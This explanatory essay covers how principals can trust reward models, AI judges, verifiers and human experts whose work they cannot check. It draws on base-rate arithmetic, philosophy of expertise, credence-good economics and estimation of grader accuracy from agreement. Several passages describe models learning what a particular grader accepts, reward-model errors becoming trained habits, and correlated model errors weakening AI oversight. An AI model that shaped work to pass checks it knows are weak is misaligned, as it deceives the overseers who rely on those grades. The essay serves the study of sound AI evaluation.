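# Trusting AI evaluators, reward models and expert graders whose work you cannot check

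## Relying on a grader you cannot check

People often have to act on work whose quality they cannot judge. A journal editor receives a proof from outside her field and sends it to a referee. A company training a language model has more answers to score than its staff can read, so it has a second model score them. The *principal* is the person or body that relies on the grade and bears the consequences if it is wrong. The *grader* is the person or system that assesses the work on the principal's behalf. A principal who cannot judge the work can rarely judge the grading either, since following a referee's report takes much the same knowledge as following the proof.

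In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team used an AI system called Aletheia to attempt 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions that a public database still listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's experts could not have read answers to all 700, so a verifier inside the system screened them first and passed 212. Mathematicians could reach a definite verdict on 200 of those, and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Anyone who had taken the verifier's approval as proof would have been wrong about two times in three, though that error rate alone does not show that the verifier was a bad grader.

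### Kinds of grader

Principals use human experts for peer review, examinations and audits, and as the standard for measuring other graders. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that experts are slow and expensive, and that they disagree with one another.

An automated test is a program that applies a fixed rule. It may run a piece of software to see whether it behaves as required, or compare a response with an *answer key*, the set of answers or tests that count as correct. Such tests are easy to run and repeatable, but they require someone to write the target down as a rule. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that most open problems in mathematics call for a proof of a general statement, and offer no object that a purpose-built program could check. Even when a program can check the solution, its programmer can make mistakes. The maintainers of an earlier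 collection of fifty open problems withdrew two of them in July 2026 because the verifier programs would not reliably have recognised a correct solution.

An *AI judge* is a language model prompted to score work, rank it, or mark it pass or fail. It can grade open-ended writing that a fixed rule can't, at a fraction of an expert's price. You et al. describe three main uses: comparing models, supplying the reward signal in training, and filtering machine-written training data. In the basic arrangement, the judge has only the text it is given. If an AI agent reports that it has saved a file, or a medical summary gives a dosage, the evidence needed to check the claim may not be in that text. Some newer judges can search for documents or rerun code before judging, though You et al. found the gains uneven.

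### How a reward model turns preferences into a score

A *reward model* differs from an AI judge in that its developers train it to produce a number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. People (or AI judges standing in for them) see a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers then take a language model and add a small output layer that gives each answer a score, r. They assume that the scores relate to the choices as follows:

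P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the difference is 2 and the model predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. To fit the scores, developers minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the recorded choices. In this example, the penalty is about 0.13 if the person chose A and about 2.13 if the person chose B, so choices the model rated unlikely change the scores most.

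The formula uses only the differences between scores, so scores of 103 and 101 would fit exactly as well as 3 and 1. The data also don't determine how scores on one prompt compare with scores on another, because each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. A score of 7 therefore means nothing on its own, and a principal who wants a pass mark has to find one by other means. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls the reward model a proxy. It recommends testing the model on comparisons that were not used to fit it.

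Labellers' choices may also be poor evidence of quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model that fits such choices well will give high scores to confident wrong answers.

During training, a reward model's scores replace human judgments. The model in training answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm then adjusts the weights of the model in training so that answers with better-than-average scores become more likely and the others less so. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the model drifts too far from a frozen copy of an earlier version, because they know that the score is only a proxy. The cycle may run for thousands or millions of batches. (A simpler method leaves the weights unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of several answers.)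 A mistake that the reward model makes regularly can become a habit of the model being trained, so it can have a wider effect than a referee's mistake, which lets one bad paper into print. Experiments have measured the size of this effect.

### False passes, false fails and the base rate

A grader makes a *false pass* when it accepts bad work and a *false fail* when it rejects good work. An overall accuracy figure counts both as errors without distinguishing them, although they harm the principal in different ways and one may be more common than the other. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, false passes made up 60 to 65% of the three best judges' errors.

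Suppose a grader passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If it grades 100 answers of which 60 are good, it passes 54 good ones and 8 bad ones, so 54 of the 62 answers it passes, or 87%, are good. If the same grader grades 100 answers of which only 10 are good, it passes 9 good ones and 18 bad ones, so only 33% of the answers it passes are good.

| Good answers in the batch | Answers passed | Good among those passed | Good among those failed |
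|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 98% | 53% |
| 60% | 62% | 87% | 16% |
| 10% | 27% | 33% | 1% |

The third column is quick to calculate using odds. A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is good by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, in any batch. Odds of 6 to 4 become 27 to 4, while odds of 1 to 9 only become 1 to 2. So a pass from the same grader deserves more trust when more of the batch is good. The last column shows the opposite pattern for rejections, which are almost always right when good answers are scarce but wrong more than half the time when good answers are plentiful.

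The second column matters to anyone who reads a pass rate as a measure of quality. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the general relation, which for this grader is share passed = 0.2 + 0.7 × share good. The pass rate overstates the share of good answers when that share is below two thirds and understates it when the share is higher. If the share of good answers rises from 10% to 60%, the pass rate rises only from 27% to 62%. A principal who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true share, though in practice the rates are themselves estimated from a sample.

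Low base rates are common in real use. The company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted in 2025, and conferences have begun to screen submissions with automatic checkers. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested such checkers on 2,526 genuine and fabricated references, then calculated how often a flag would be right if 2% of citations were fabricated, which they consider realistic. The best independent tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 48% of the fabrications and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine references. In 10,000 citations, that would mean about 95 correct flags and 490 false ones, so only 16% of flags would be right. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the fabrications but also flagged 70% of the genuine references, so fewer than one in 35 of its flags would be right.

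The Erdős result now looks less damning. Few of Aletheia's answers to open problems can have been right to begin with, so even a decent verifier would have passed mostly bad ones. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system did much better on easier mathematics. Given 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, it returned 29 solutions, with an accuracy of 96%. On doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the questions and got over 82% of those right. The low base rate of good answers is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the underlying models differed somewhat between the runs and harder mathematics presumably also makes the verifier worse.

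A grader's error rate varies with the kind of work it grades. *BenGER* (2026), a study of legal reasoning in German law, used a statistical test to check whether an AI judge could stand in for an expert. The judge passed the test when grading solutions written by people but failed it when grading solutions written by language models. The comparison relies on a single expert, so it is suggestive at most, but it is a reason not to assume that an error rate measured on one kind of work will hold for another.

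A low enough false-pass rate can also make up for a low base rate. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran an AI verifier over 214 candidate proofs for research problems that their expert collaborators believed to be unsolved. It passed 17, and the experts accepted all 17. If nearly all the other candidates were bad, a grader with a 20% false-pass rate would have let about forty bad proofs through. An and colleagues call their result a false-positive rate of zero, meaning the share of passes that were bad, but most statisticians use the phrase for the share of bad work that passes. In the bottom row of the table, 67% of passes are bad while 20% of bad work passes, so it is worth asking which figure a vendor is quoting.

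### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how consistently a grader gives the same work the same grade, or how closely several graders agree. *Validity* is how well the grade measures the quality the principal cares about. A grader that fails everything is perfectly reliable but useless. The smaller open-weight models that Kim and colleagues tried came close to this, flagging more than 95% of the references, whether genuine or fabricated.

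Less extreme cases are harder to spot. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three AI judges and three people score analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the AI judges agreed with one another far more than the people did (0.41 against 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Yet each AI judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). That average may be a poor yardstick, since the people agreed so little, but the agreement among the AI judges gave no assurance that they were tracking what the human readers valued. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that judges with high agreement scores could still lead researchers to report nonexistent differences between systems, and that on rating scales the risk could peak where agreement was high.

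The Erdős project shows that an answer can be logically valid and still miss the intended question. The mathematicians found 63 answers technically correct, but only 13 of them addressed what Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 were valid arguments about a flawed or misread statement, and many were trivial. Formal proof-checking software would not have caught this, because it checks a proof only against the statement it is given.

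### What the principal can observe and do

A principal who cannot judge the work can still learn something about the grader. The most direct evidence is the grader's *track record*, meaning its past accuracy on *checked cases*. These are items whose correct grade the principal has established by other means, with some effort. Aletheia's results show that a track record on Olympiad problems is a poor guide to accuracy on open problems.

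Consistency is easier to test, since the test doesn't require knowing the right answers. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) paraphrased responses, changed their length or layout, and submitted identical copies, to see whether an AI judge's grade moved when it should not. They also rewrote responses so that the correct verdict flipped, to see whether the grade moved when it should. None of their four judges was reliable throughout. Blank lines, extra spaces and indentation reduced reliability the most on two of the three benchmarks that included layout changes. They used only ten to sixteen items per benchmark, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The principal learns more from a failed test than from a passed one, because two different grades for the same work cannot both be right, but a judge can give the same wrong grade every time.

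Incentives can also make a grader unreliable. A referee may owe the author a favour, or earn the same fee for a careless report as for a careful one. AI graders aren't paid, but the way they were made can bias their verdicts in a similar way. An and colleagues saw more false passes when the same model wrote and checked the proofs, even in separate sessions. Feng and colleagues suggest that one reason models overlook their own flaws may be that training rewards guessing.

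Based on these signs, the principal can rely on the grader fully and treat its verdict as final. It can also rely on it within limits, accepting grades only on the kind of work where the record is good, or only in one direction. DeepMind did the latter when it let the verifier discard answers but had people read the ones that passed. The principal can also give the grader less weight, treating a pass as limited evidence. The multiplier of 4.5 in the worked example would fall to 2 if the grader passed 45% of bad answers, and to 1, which is no evidence at all, if it passed 90% of them. The principal can add checks, as Kim and colleagues advise for citation flags, which they regard as a prompt for human review. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, rejected papers outright only where it had confirmed the fabrication. As a last resort, the principal can remove the grader, as happened with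 the two faulty verifier programs, but something else must then do the grading, because the principal cannot.

Evidence on how to respond to a grader you cannot check comes from several fields. Philosophers and economists have argued over whether a layperson can identify a trustworthy expert, and statisticians have worked out how much you can conclude from agreement between graders or from a handful of checked cases. Experimenters have varied the incentives of human graders, compared AI judges with experts, and deliberately trained models on the scores of imperfect graders. Companies have described reward signals that went wrong, and auditors have re-examined answer keys that experts had approved. A smaller body of research covers work that has no answer key.

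## Arguments about whether a layperson can choose a trustworthy expert

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether someone without medical knowledge could tell a real doctor from an impostor. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson who relies on an expert does so blindly. In *Experts* (2001), Goldman tried to show that the layperson can do somewhat better.

Goldman imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other, has no opinion of his own that he trusts, and lacks the time or ability to become an expert first. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might still use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. Someone who relies on a single grader has no second one to compare it with, but the same kinds of evidence are relevant to whether to trust it.

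Goldman was writing about human experts, whom he defines as people with a substantial body of true beliefs in a field and the skill to reach true answers to new questions in it. Philosophers dispute whether AI systems have beliefs. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) avoids this dispute by basing authority on reliability and a superior position to know. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) likewise holds that a system needs no understanding so long as it tracks the truth reliably. A principal can accept this, since a correct grade is equally useful whatever produced it. But the kinds of evidence Goldman proposes for judging experts may not work as well for judging a machine.

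### Arguments and the manner of arguing

An expert's argument usually can't convince a novice directly, because he can't see whether its premises are true and support the conclusion. Much of the argument consists of what Goldman calls *esoteric* statements, whose truth only people with the relevant knowledge can check. *Exoteric* statements are the ones a novice can check for himself.

Goldman thinks the novice may still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and her opponent leaves her objections unanswered, that is some sign that she knows more, even though the novice can't tell whether her answers are right. Goldman puts much less weight on how quickly and smoothly an expert answers, because a well-coached witness can do both without the knowledge. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's demeanour is an especially poor guide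 where people pay for it, as they do in trials.

A sign raises the odds that a grader is good only if good graders show it more often than bad ones. Language models weaken even the better of these signs, because they can reply fluently to any objection, whether or not the reply is sound. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term *epistemia* for the condition in which plausible language replaces testing a claim. Displaying a model's step-by-step reasoning may make the problem worse. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links such displays to a perception that the system knows better, and to deference.

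Lange makes nearly the opposite complaint, that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt and so give users no warning of a mistake. This is truer of an image classifier that returns only a diagnosis than of a current chatbot, which will write out doubts at length. But written doubts help only if they appear more often when the model is wrong, and a principal needs cases with checked answers to find out whether they do.

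It is still worth checking the details in a grader's report that a layperson can verify, such as whether a cited paper exists and whether a quoted sentence appears in the submission. Mistakes there count against the grader, but finding none is only weak evidence that the rest of the report is right.

### What a second opinion adds

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts, because a university that awards a degree certifies that the holder has mastered methods and facts the university's own experts accept. A layperson who relies on either credentials or supporting opinions must therefore decide how much one expert's backing for another should count.

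His test case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Let X stand for the guru's believing some claim H, and Y for a follower's believing it. The weight of the two opinions together is a product:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first bracket is how much evidence the guru's opinion provides alone, and the second is how much the follower adds. A blind follower agrees with the guru whether H is true or false, so the second bracket is 1/1 and he adds nothing. A follower who goes along with the guru 80% of the time, whether H is true or false, also adds nothing, because the ratio is still 1. A follower's agreement adds evidence only if he would be less likely to go along with the guru's mistakes than with the guru's true beliefs.

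The grader from the earlier example, which passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, shows how much this matters. In a batch where 10% of the answers are good, its pass leaves a 33% chance that an answer is good. Suppose a second grader also passes the answer:

| How the second grader works | Odds multiplied by | Chance the answer is good |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the first verdict | 1 | 33% |
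| Rereads the answer, catches half of the false passes and overturns no correct ones | 2 | 50% |
| Grades independently, with the same error rates | 4.5 | 69% |

To an outsider, all three cases look like two graders agreeing. Goldman concludes that a novice can't simply side with the larger group, since a smaller one may carry more weight if its members are more reliable and more independent. He thinks dependence is common even where nobody copies, because experts in the same field have often learned from the same people.

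Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that supporters who simply follow an expert can still add evidence, and gives a qualified defence of going by the number of supporters on each side. As Alves and Posselt reconstruct his argument in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, the probabilities in Goldman's formula measure what it is reasonable for the novice to believe on his evidence, and a follower's support can be part of that evidence. For example, people who believe whatever their local weather forecaster predicts may know no meteorology, but they have seen whether it rained. They may be good judges of forecasters even if they can't forecast well themselves, so their trust gives a newcomer some evidence that the forecaster is reliable.

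Barnett's account in *Belief Dependence* resolves much of this disagreement. He holds that a second opinion adds nothing if, knowing the first, you could have predicted it with certainty. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam, but only after judging her reliable. His copying shows you that he considers her reliable. If you already knew that, seeing her answer on his paper tells you nothing more.

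The same is true of the forecaster's followers. Their choice of forecaster is evidence about her, but once you have counted that choice, their belief in tomorrow's forecast adds no further evidence. So a principal may reasonably count other customers' trust in a grader's favour, provided they had some way to find out how good the grader was, but he shouldn't count their acceptance of a particular grade as further evidence that the grade is right.

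Customers may also have followed one another. Hirshleifer's *The Blind Leading the Blind* describes an *informational cascade*, in which each person does best to imitate those who chose earlier, regardless of his own information. Later choices then reveal almost nothing, and trusted new information can quickly reverse the trend. Coady uses the idea to explain what is right in Goldman's principle. An AI judge could become standard this way if each laboratory adopted it because others had.

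Another of Barnett's examples resembles AI graders more closely than the guru example does. Millions of people tell the sex of chickens by their strut, and one woman, Dawn, does it by their head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions call a chicken male and Dawn calls it female, it is equally likely to be either. Without Dawn's judgment, the chance that it is male would be 90%, whether one person or a million used the strut method. This holds even if each of the millions discovered the method independently.

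Copies of one language model are in much the same position. Asking the model a hundred times can average out random variation between answers, but it can't expose an error the model makes every time. Two models from different companies may be more independent, though their training data may overlap.

The argument for trusting experts by their credentials applies only partly to AI. Goldman accepts that if some experts have proved themselves, the people they train probably have comparable skill. But a model trained to imitate a proven expert's grades may have learned only the superficial features that usually went with those grades. A model's closest equivalent to a degree is a benchmark score, which may no longer apply once the developer updates the model under the same name.

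### Interests and biases

If one of two experts has a reason to mislead and the other has none, Goldman thinks the novice may prefer the disinterested one. Evidence of such a motive is often easy to get. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could reflect which drugs companies chose to study. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to see, because there may be no unbiased expert to compare with.

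Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, found that an expert's concern for her reputation for accuracy can distort her reports. In their model, an expert has private information and wants others to think it is accurate. She typically has a reason not to report it truthfully, and can credibly convey only part of it. For example, a referee might notice a faint sign that a celebrated result is wrong. If she mentions it and the result stands, she looks like a poor reader, so she may keep quiet even though the editor would want to know.

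Lange lists freedom from social and economic pressure as one of the attractions of AI systems, but the people who build and sell them are under such pressure. A company may sell both an AI judge and the models it grades, or train the judge on ratings from customers who like praise. A layperson can still use evidence about these pressures, but has to ask about the developer's interests.

### Track records

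Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. The puzzle is how the novice can score the expert's past answers when, as a novice, he doesn't know the correct ones.

His solution is that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to tell. Similarly, a car owner who can't fix an engine can tell that it runs after a mechanic's repair. An expert who repeatedly picks the right answer from thousands of possibilities is unlikely to have done so by luck. Once a few experts have proved themselves this way, a novice can extend some trust to people those experts have trained or recommended.

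A layperson often can't get an expert's track record. A juror, for example, can't investigate how often an expert witness has been right before. Track records are easier to get for AI graders, because a principal can run a fixed model on a thousand old cases in an afternoon, which no human referee would agree to do. The old cases must resemble the new work, and the model must not have seen them in training.

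A good track record shows only that a source is reliable on average. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that such a source can still fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in a particular case. It draws on the philosopher Edward Craig's idea that a good informant needs some detectable mark by which an inquirer can tell when to rely on him.

Some philosophers draw a strong conclusion from track records: if an authority reliably does better than you, you should replace your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing in your own judgment can only lower your accuracy. Lange rejects this *preemption* view for AI. He wants users to treat an AI verdict as a weighty reason alongside their own, and lists four grounds for withholding deference:

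- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself.
- The system shows systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

A doctor using a diagnostic system can act on all of these. A principal who can't judge the work has few reasons of his own to weigh, and Lange grants that preemption is most appealing then. But he can often notice that the work is of a new kind or that another grader disagrees.

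### Credence goods

For some work, nothing that happens later shows whether the expert was right. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term *credence good* for something whose quality the buyer can't judge without great expense, even after using it. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, because the patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased.

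Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer brought the later theory together in 2006. In their basic model, the customer has either a minor or a major problem, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap treatment cures only the minor problem, and an expensive one cures either. The seller can cheat by providing the cheap treatment when the customer needs the expensive one (undertreatment), providing the expensive one when the cheap one would do (overtreatment), or providing the cheap one and billing for the expensive one (overcharging).

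Suppose a cheap repair costs a garage $20 and a thorough one $60. If it charges $50 and $120, it makes $30 on the cheap repair and $60 on the thorough one, so it has a reason to overtreat by selling the thorough repair to customers who need only the cheap one. If it charges $50 and $90, it makes $30 either way and has no financial reason to lie about which repair is needed. But equal profits remove the incentive to cheat only under *verifiability*, meaning that the customer can confirm which repair the garage did. Otherwise the garage can do the cheap repair, charge $90 for the thorough one and make $70.

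*Liability* requires the garage to fix a car that still doesn't run, so the garage gains nothing from undertreatment. It may still overcharge, but the car gets the repair it needs. In the basic model, either condition is enough to secure the right treatment if customers are alike and stay with the seller who diagnosed them. Another remedy is to separate diagnosis from treatment. A mechanic who only diagnoses earns nothing by exaggerating, though the customer may have to pay two people to look at the same engine.

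Grading is often a credence good, meaning that the buyer can't judge its quality even after receiving it, since a careful reading and a quick skim can both end in a pass. Graders can be held liable only for errors that are discovered, and a principal can expose some of these by hiding cases that have already been checked among the ordinary work. He can also make the work partly verifiable by asking for a record of which tests the grader ran or which documents it opened, and he can avoid graders who sell the remedy for the faults they find.

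The theory assumes that the seller knows which treatment is right, and covers only whether he gains by lying. A referee who lacks the expertise to assess a paper isn't hiding anything, and neither is an AI judge that misses a gap in a proof. Better incentives don't make an incompetent judge competent, though they may discourage an AI vendor from running a cheaper model than the one it bills for. Experiments have tested how much payment changes human graders' behaviour.

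### Whether checking is easier than doing

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that the client's ignorance is the main limit on outsourcing intellectual work. He was criticising plans to have AI systems work out how to make more powerful AI systems safe. He illustrated the point with a comedy sketch in which a client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink, and an engineer can't convince her that the request makes no sense.

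A client who knows too little about the subject asks for the wrong thing and can't tell a real expert from a confident fraud. She may also not notice that the result is bad, in which case she can't learn by trial and error. Wentworth advises clients to learn more of the subject themselves, and he thinks even partial knowledge helps.

Critics replied that people regularly succeed in outsourcing work they couldn't do themselves, because checking is often easier than doing. President Kennedy couldn't have designed a moon rocket, but anyone could see whether the astronauts landed and came home. Wentworth answered that most everyday outsourcing succeeds because the client could have done the work, the product is standard, or other experts catch the worst mistakes. He gave the example of an uncle who commissioned an app for his small business and could see that it was slow and full of bugs, but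 that hadn't helped him choose a competent developer.

Goldman's distinction explains why both sides have good examples. The critics are right where success becomes exoteric, meaning that laypeople can check it, soon enough to act on, as with the moon landing. Vaccines are harder to judge because showing that one works takes a controlled trial. Running a trial requires expertise, but the same general expertise applies to many products. In the eighteenth century, a king could not have bought a reliable test of a smallpox remedy at any price, because nobody yet had a standard way to run one.

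Some qualities of a piece of work are easy to check and others are not. An app's owner will notice crashes within a week, but may learn of a security hole only when someone exploits it. Software can verify every step of a formal proof, but someone still has to judge whether the theorem is the intended one, as with Aletheia's answers to Erdős's questions. Proposals to have AI systems criticise one another's work aim to expand what a principal can check.

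Work is also harder to check when someone has shaped it to pass the check. A house buyer who can spot an honest builder's mistakes may miss the same faults when a dishonest builder has plastered over them. The critics' reply is therefore weaker for a model that has learned in training what a particular grader accepts.

### Judging the process behind the work

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing in 2025 about the same plans for AI safety research, is more hopeful than Wentworth. He distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. If professors write a textbook on string theory, you could assess it by working through the physics, or by asking who the professors are and how they wrote it. Most real evaluation mixes the two. Credentials, interests and track records are evidence about the process, so a principal who can't follow the work relies almost entirely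 on such evidence.

Carlsmith argues that human researchers may be able to recognise good work only when people produce it. He is replying to the argument that if researchers could eventually solve a problem themselves, they must be able to recognise a good solution from an AI, and so could outsource the problem to it. You often have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good research and not merely to please you or game the review. Such evidence may be harder to get about an AI, in which case its output has to withstand closer checking. He expects the checking to be manageable where experiments or formal methods can test the work. He is more worried about conceptual research, where the main check is for people to think it over, and where researchers already disagree about which existing work is good.

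The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein offer a test that a layperson can apply to how an expert's intuition was formed. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were often excellent. In 2009 they agreed that to trust an expert's intuition, the environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters often meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. An expert's confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel equally sure whether or not they meet these conditions.

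Feedback can also mislead when a judgment affects the outcome used to check it. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with unwashed hands, and so gave them the disease. An editor who judges a referee by how papers fare later faces a milder version of this problem, because a rejection can itself keep a good paper from being noticed.

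Many graders fail the feedback condition. A referee rarely learns whether a proof she approved was sound. A reward model gets abundant feedback in training, but only about which answers labellers preferred. A verifier trained on problems with known solutions gets feedback on correctness, so it comes closer to meeting the condition, at least on similar problems.

A principal can use arguments like these to decide what to ask, but needs evidence to answer the questions. On Barnett's account, the value of a second AI judge depends on how predictable its verdict was from the first one's, and you can find that out only by running both on the same work. Whether checking is easier than doing depends on how often checkers miss the faults that matter, and to measure that, someone has to plant faults or find them another way.

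## What agreement between graders shows when no right answers are known

When several graders mark the same work, a principal can count how often they agree, even if he can't tell which of them is right. Under certain conditions, those counts are enough to work out how accurate each grader is. The most important condition is that the graders don't tend to make mistakes on the same items, which language models often do.

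### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Suppose each grader marks every item pass or fail. Grader 1 is right with probability p₁ and grader 2 with probability p₂. Assume that each is as accurate on good work as on bad, and that knowing where one grader went wrong tells you nothing about where the other did. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

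Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a neater form:

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

If p is a grader's accuracy, 2p − 1 is 0 for a grader who tosses a coin and 1 for a perfect one. Two graders give only one equation, from their agreement rate, for two unknown accuracies. An agreement rate of 0.74 could come from accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, or from a perfect grader and one who is right 74% of the time. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* likewise argues that you can't work out doctors' error rates from two fallible observers, but you can from three independent ones, such as three radiologists who assess the same patients.

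A third grader adds two more equations. Multiply the two that involve grader 1, divide by the one that doesn't, and graders 2 and 3 cancel out:

2p₁ − 1 = √[(2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)]

Suppose graders 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The three values of 2a − 1 are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For grader 1 the formula gives √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.9. The same calculation gives accuracies of 0.8 for grader 2 and 0.7 for grader 3, again without using any right answers.

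The principal has to assume that the graders are better than chance, because three graders who were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree exactly as often as these three.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derived an equivalent formula in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014). *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) had already given a more general method, motivated by errors in patients' records. It allows for questions with more than two answers and for observers whose error rate depends on the true answer. The second feature matters for grading because some graders are lenient. Two graders who each pass half of all bad work will make many of their mistakes on the same items, even if they work independently, and this extra agreement would make the simple formula overestimate their accuracy.

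Their method starts with a rough guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, and calculates each grader's error rates as if that guess were correct. It then uses those rates to work out how probable each answer is for each item, giving more weight to the graders who seem more accurate, and repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing. If good and bad work are equally common, and grader 1 of the three graders above passes an item that the other two fail, the item has a 49% chance of being good, so the best grader's verdict counts for almost as much as the other two combined.

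### What happens when graders share errors

If the three accuracies stay the same but graders 2 and 3 share some misconceptions, both might be wrong on 15% of items instead of the 6% expected if their errors were independent. Their agreement rate would then rise from 0.62 to 0.80, while grader 1's agreement with each of them would stay the same.

| Grader | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if 2 and 3 share errors |
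|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The best grader now looks worst, and anyone who used these estimates to weight the votes would be badly overconfident. If grader 1 passes an item and the others fail it, the estimates imply a chance below 2% that the item is good. The true chance is about 68%, because graders 2 and 3 are so often wrong together.

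The principal can't tell from three graders' agreement rates whether their errors are independent, because three equations in three unknowns fit perfectly either way. Adding a fourth grader helps a little, because there are then six agreement rates and only four unknowns. Different trios may give conflicting estimates for the same grader, which is a sign that some of the graders share errors.

But there is no conflict if all the graders follow the same wrong standard, so agreement is evidence that graders are reliable, but not that their standard is valid. For example, three graders might pass whatever sounds confident, and recognise confidence correctly 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The formula will return 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 as their accuracies, but if sounding confident matches being right on only 60% of items, their real accuracies are 0.58, 0.56 and 0.54.

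Platanios and colleagues tested the assumption that classifiers err independently on a system that reads web pages and sorts phrases into categories, such as whether "Monongahela" is a river. Each of the system's classifiers used different clues, such as the adjectives or the verbs near a phrase. The researchers had the right answers but hid them from the estimation method. Assuming independence, they estimated the error rates of three classifiers to within 2.8 percentage points on average. An error of that size matters more in the categories where the true error rates were below 10%, and some of the estimates were impossible values. The system's designers had tried to make the classifiers err independently, but pairs of classifiers were wrong together roughly nine times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

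They did much better when they relaxed the assumption. They chose the error rates that fit the observed agreement while making the errors as close to independent as possible. With four classifiers, the average miss fell to 0.5 points, and the method ranked the classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. On a harder task, telling from brain scans which of two passages a person was reading, the misses were about 11 points with four classifiers and 4 with eight.

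This is encouraging, but the relaxed method still selects the explanation with the least overlap in errors. For the three graders in the table it would return the same wrong estimates, because 0.75, 0.97 and 0.82 fit the agreement rates with no shared errors. So a principal needs to know how much his graders' errors overlap.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. In a public collection of results from 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second public collection, covering 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer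 more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, both missed about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those.

Random choice is a weak baseline, since people also fall for the more tempting wrong options. For pass/fail grading, it matters more whether two graders err on the same items, because each item has only one wrong verdict and graders who both err must both give it.

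Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that covers both kinds of overlap. They call it CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

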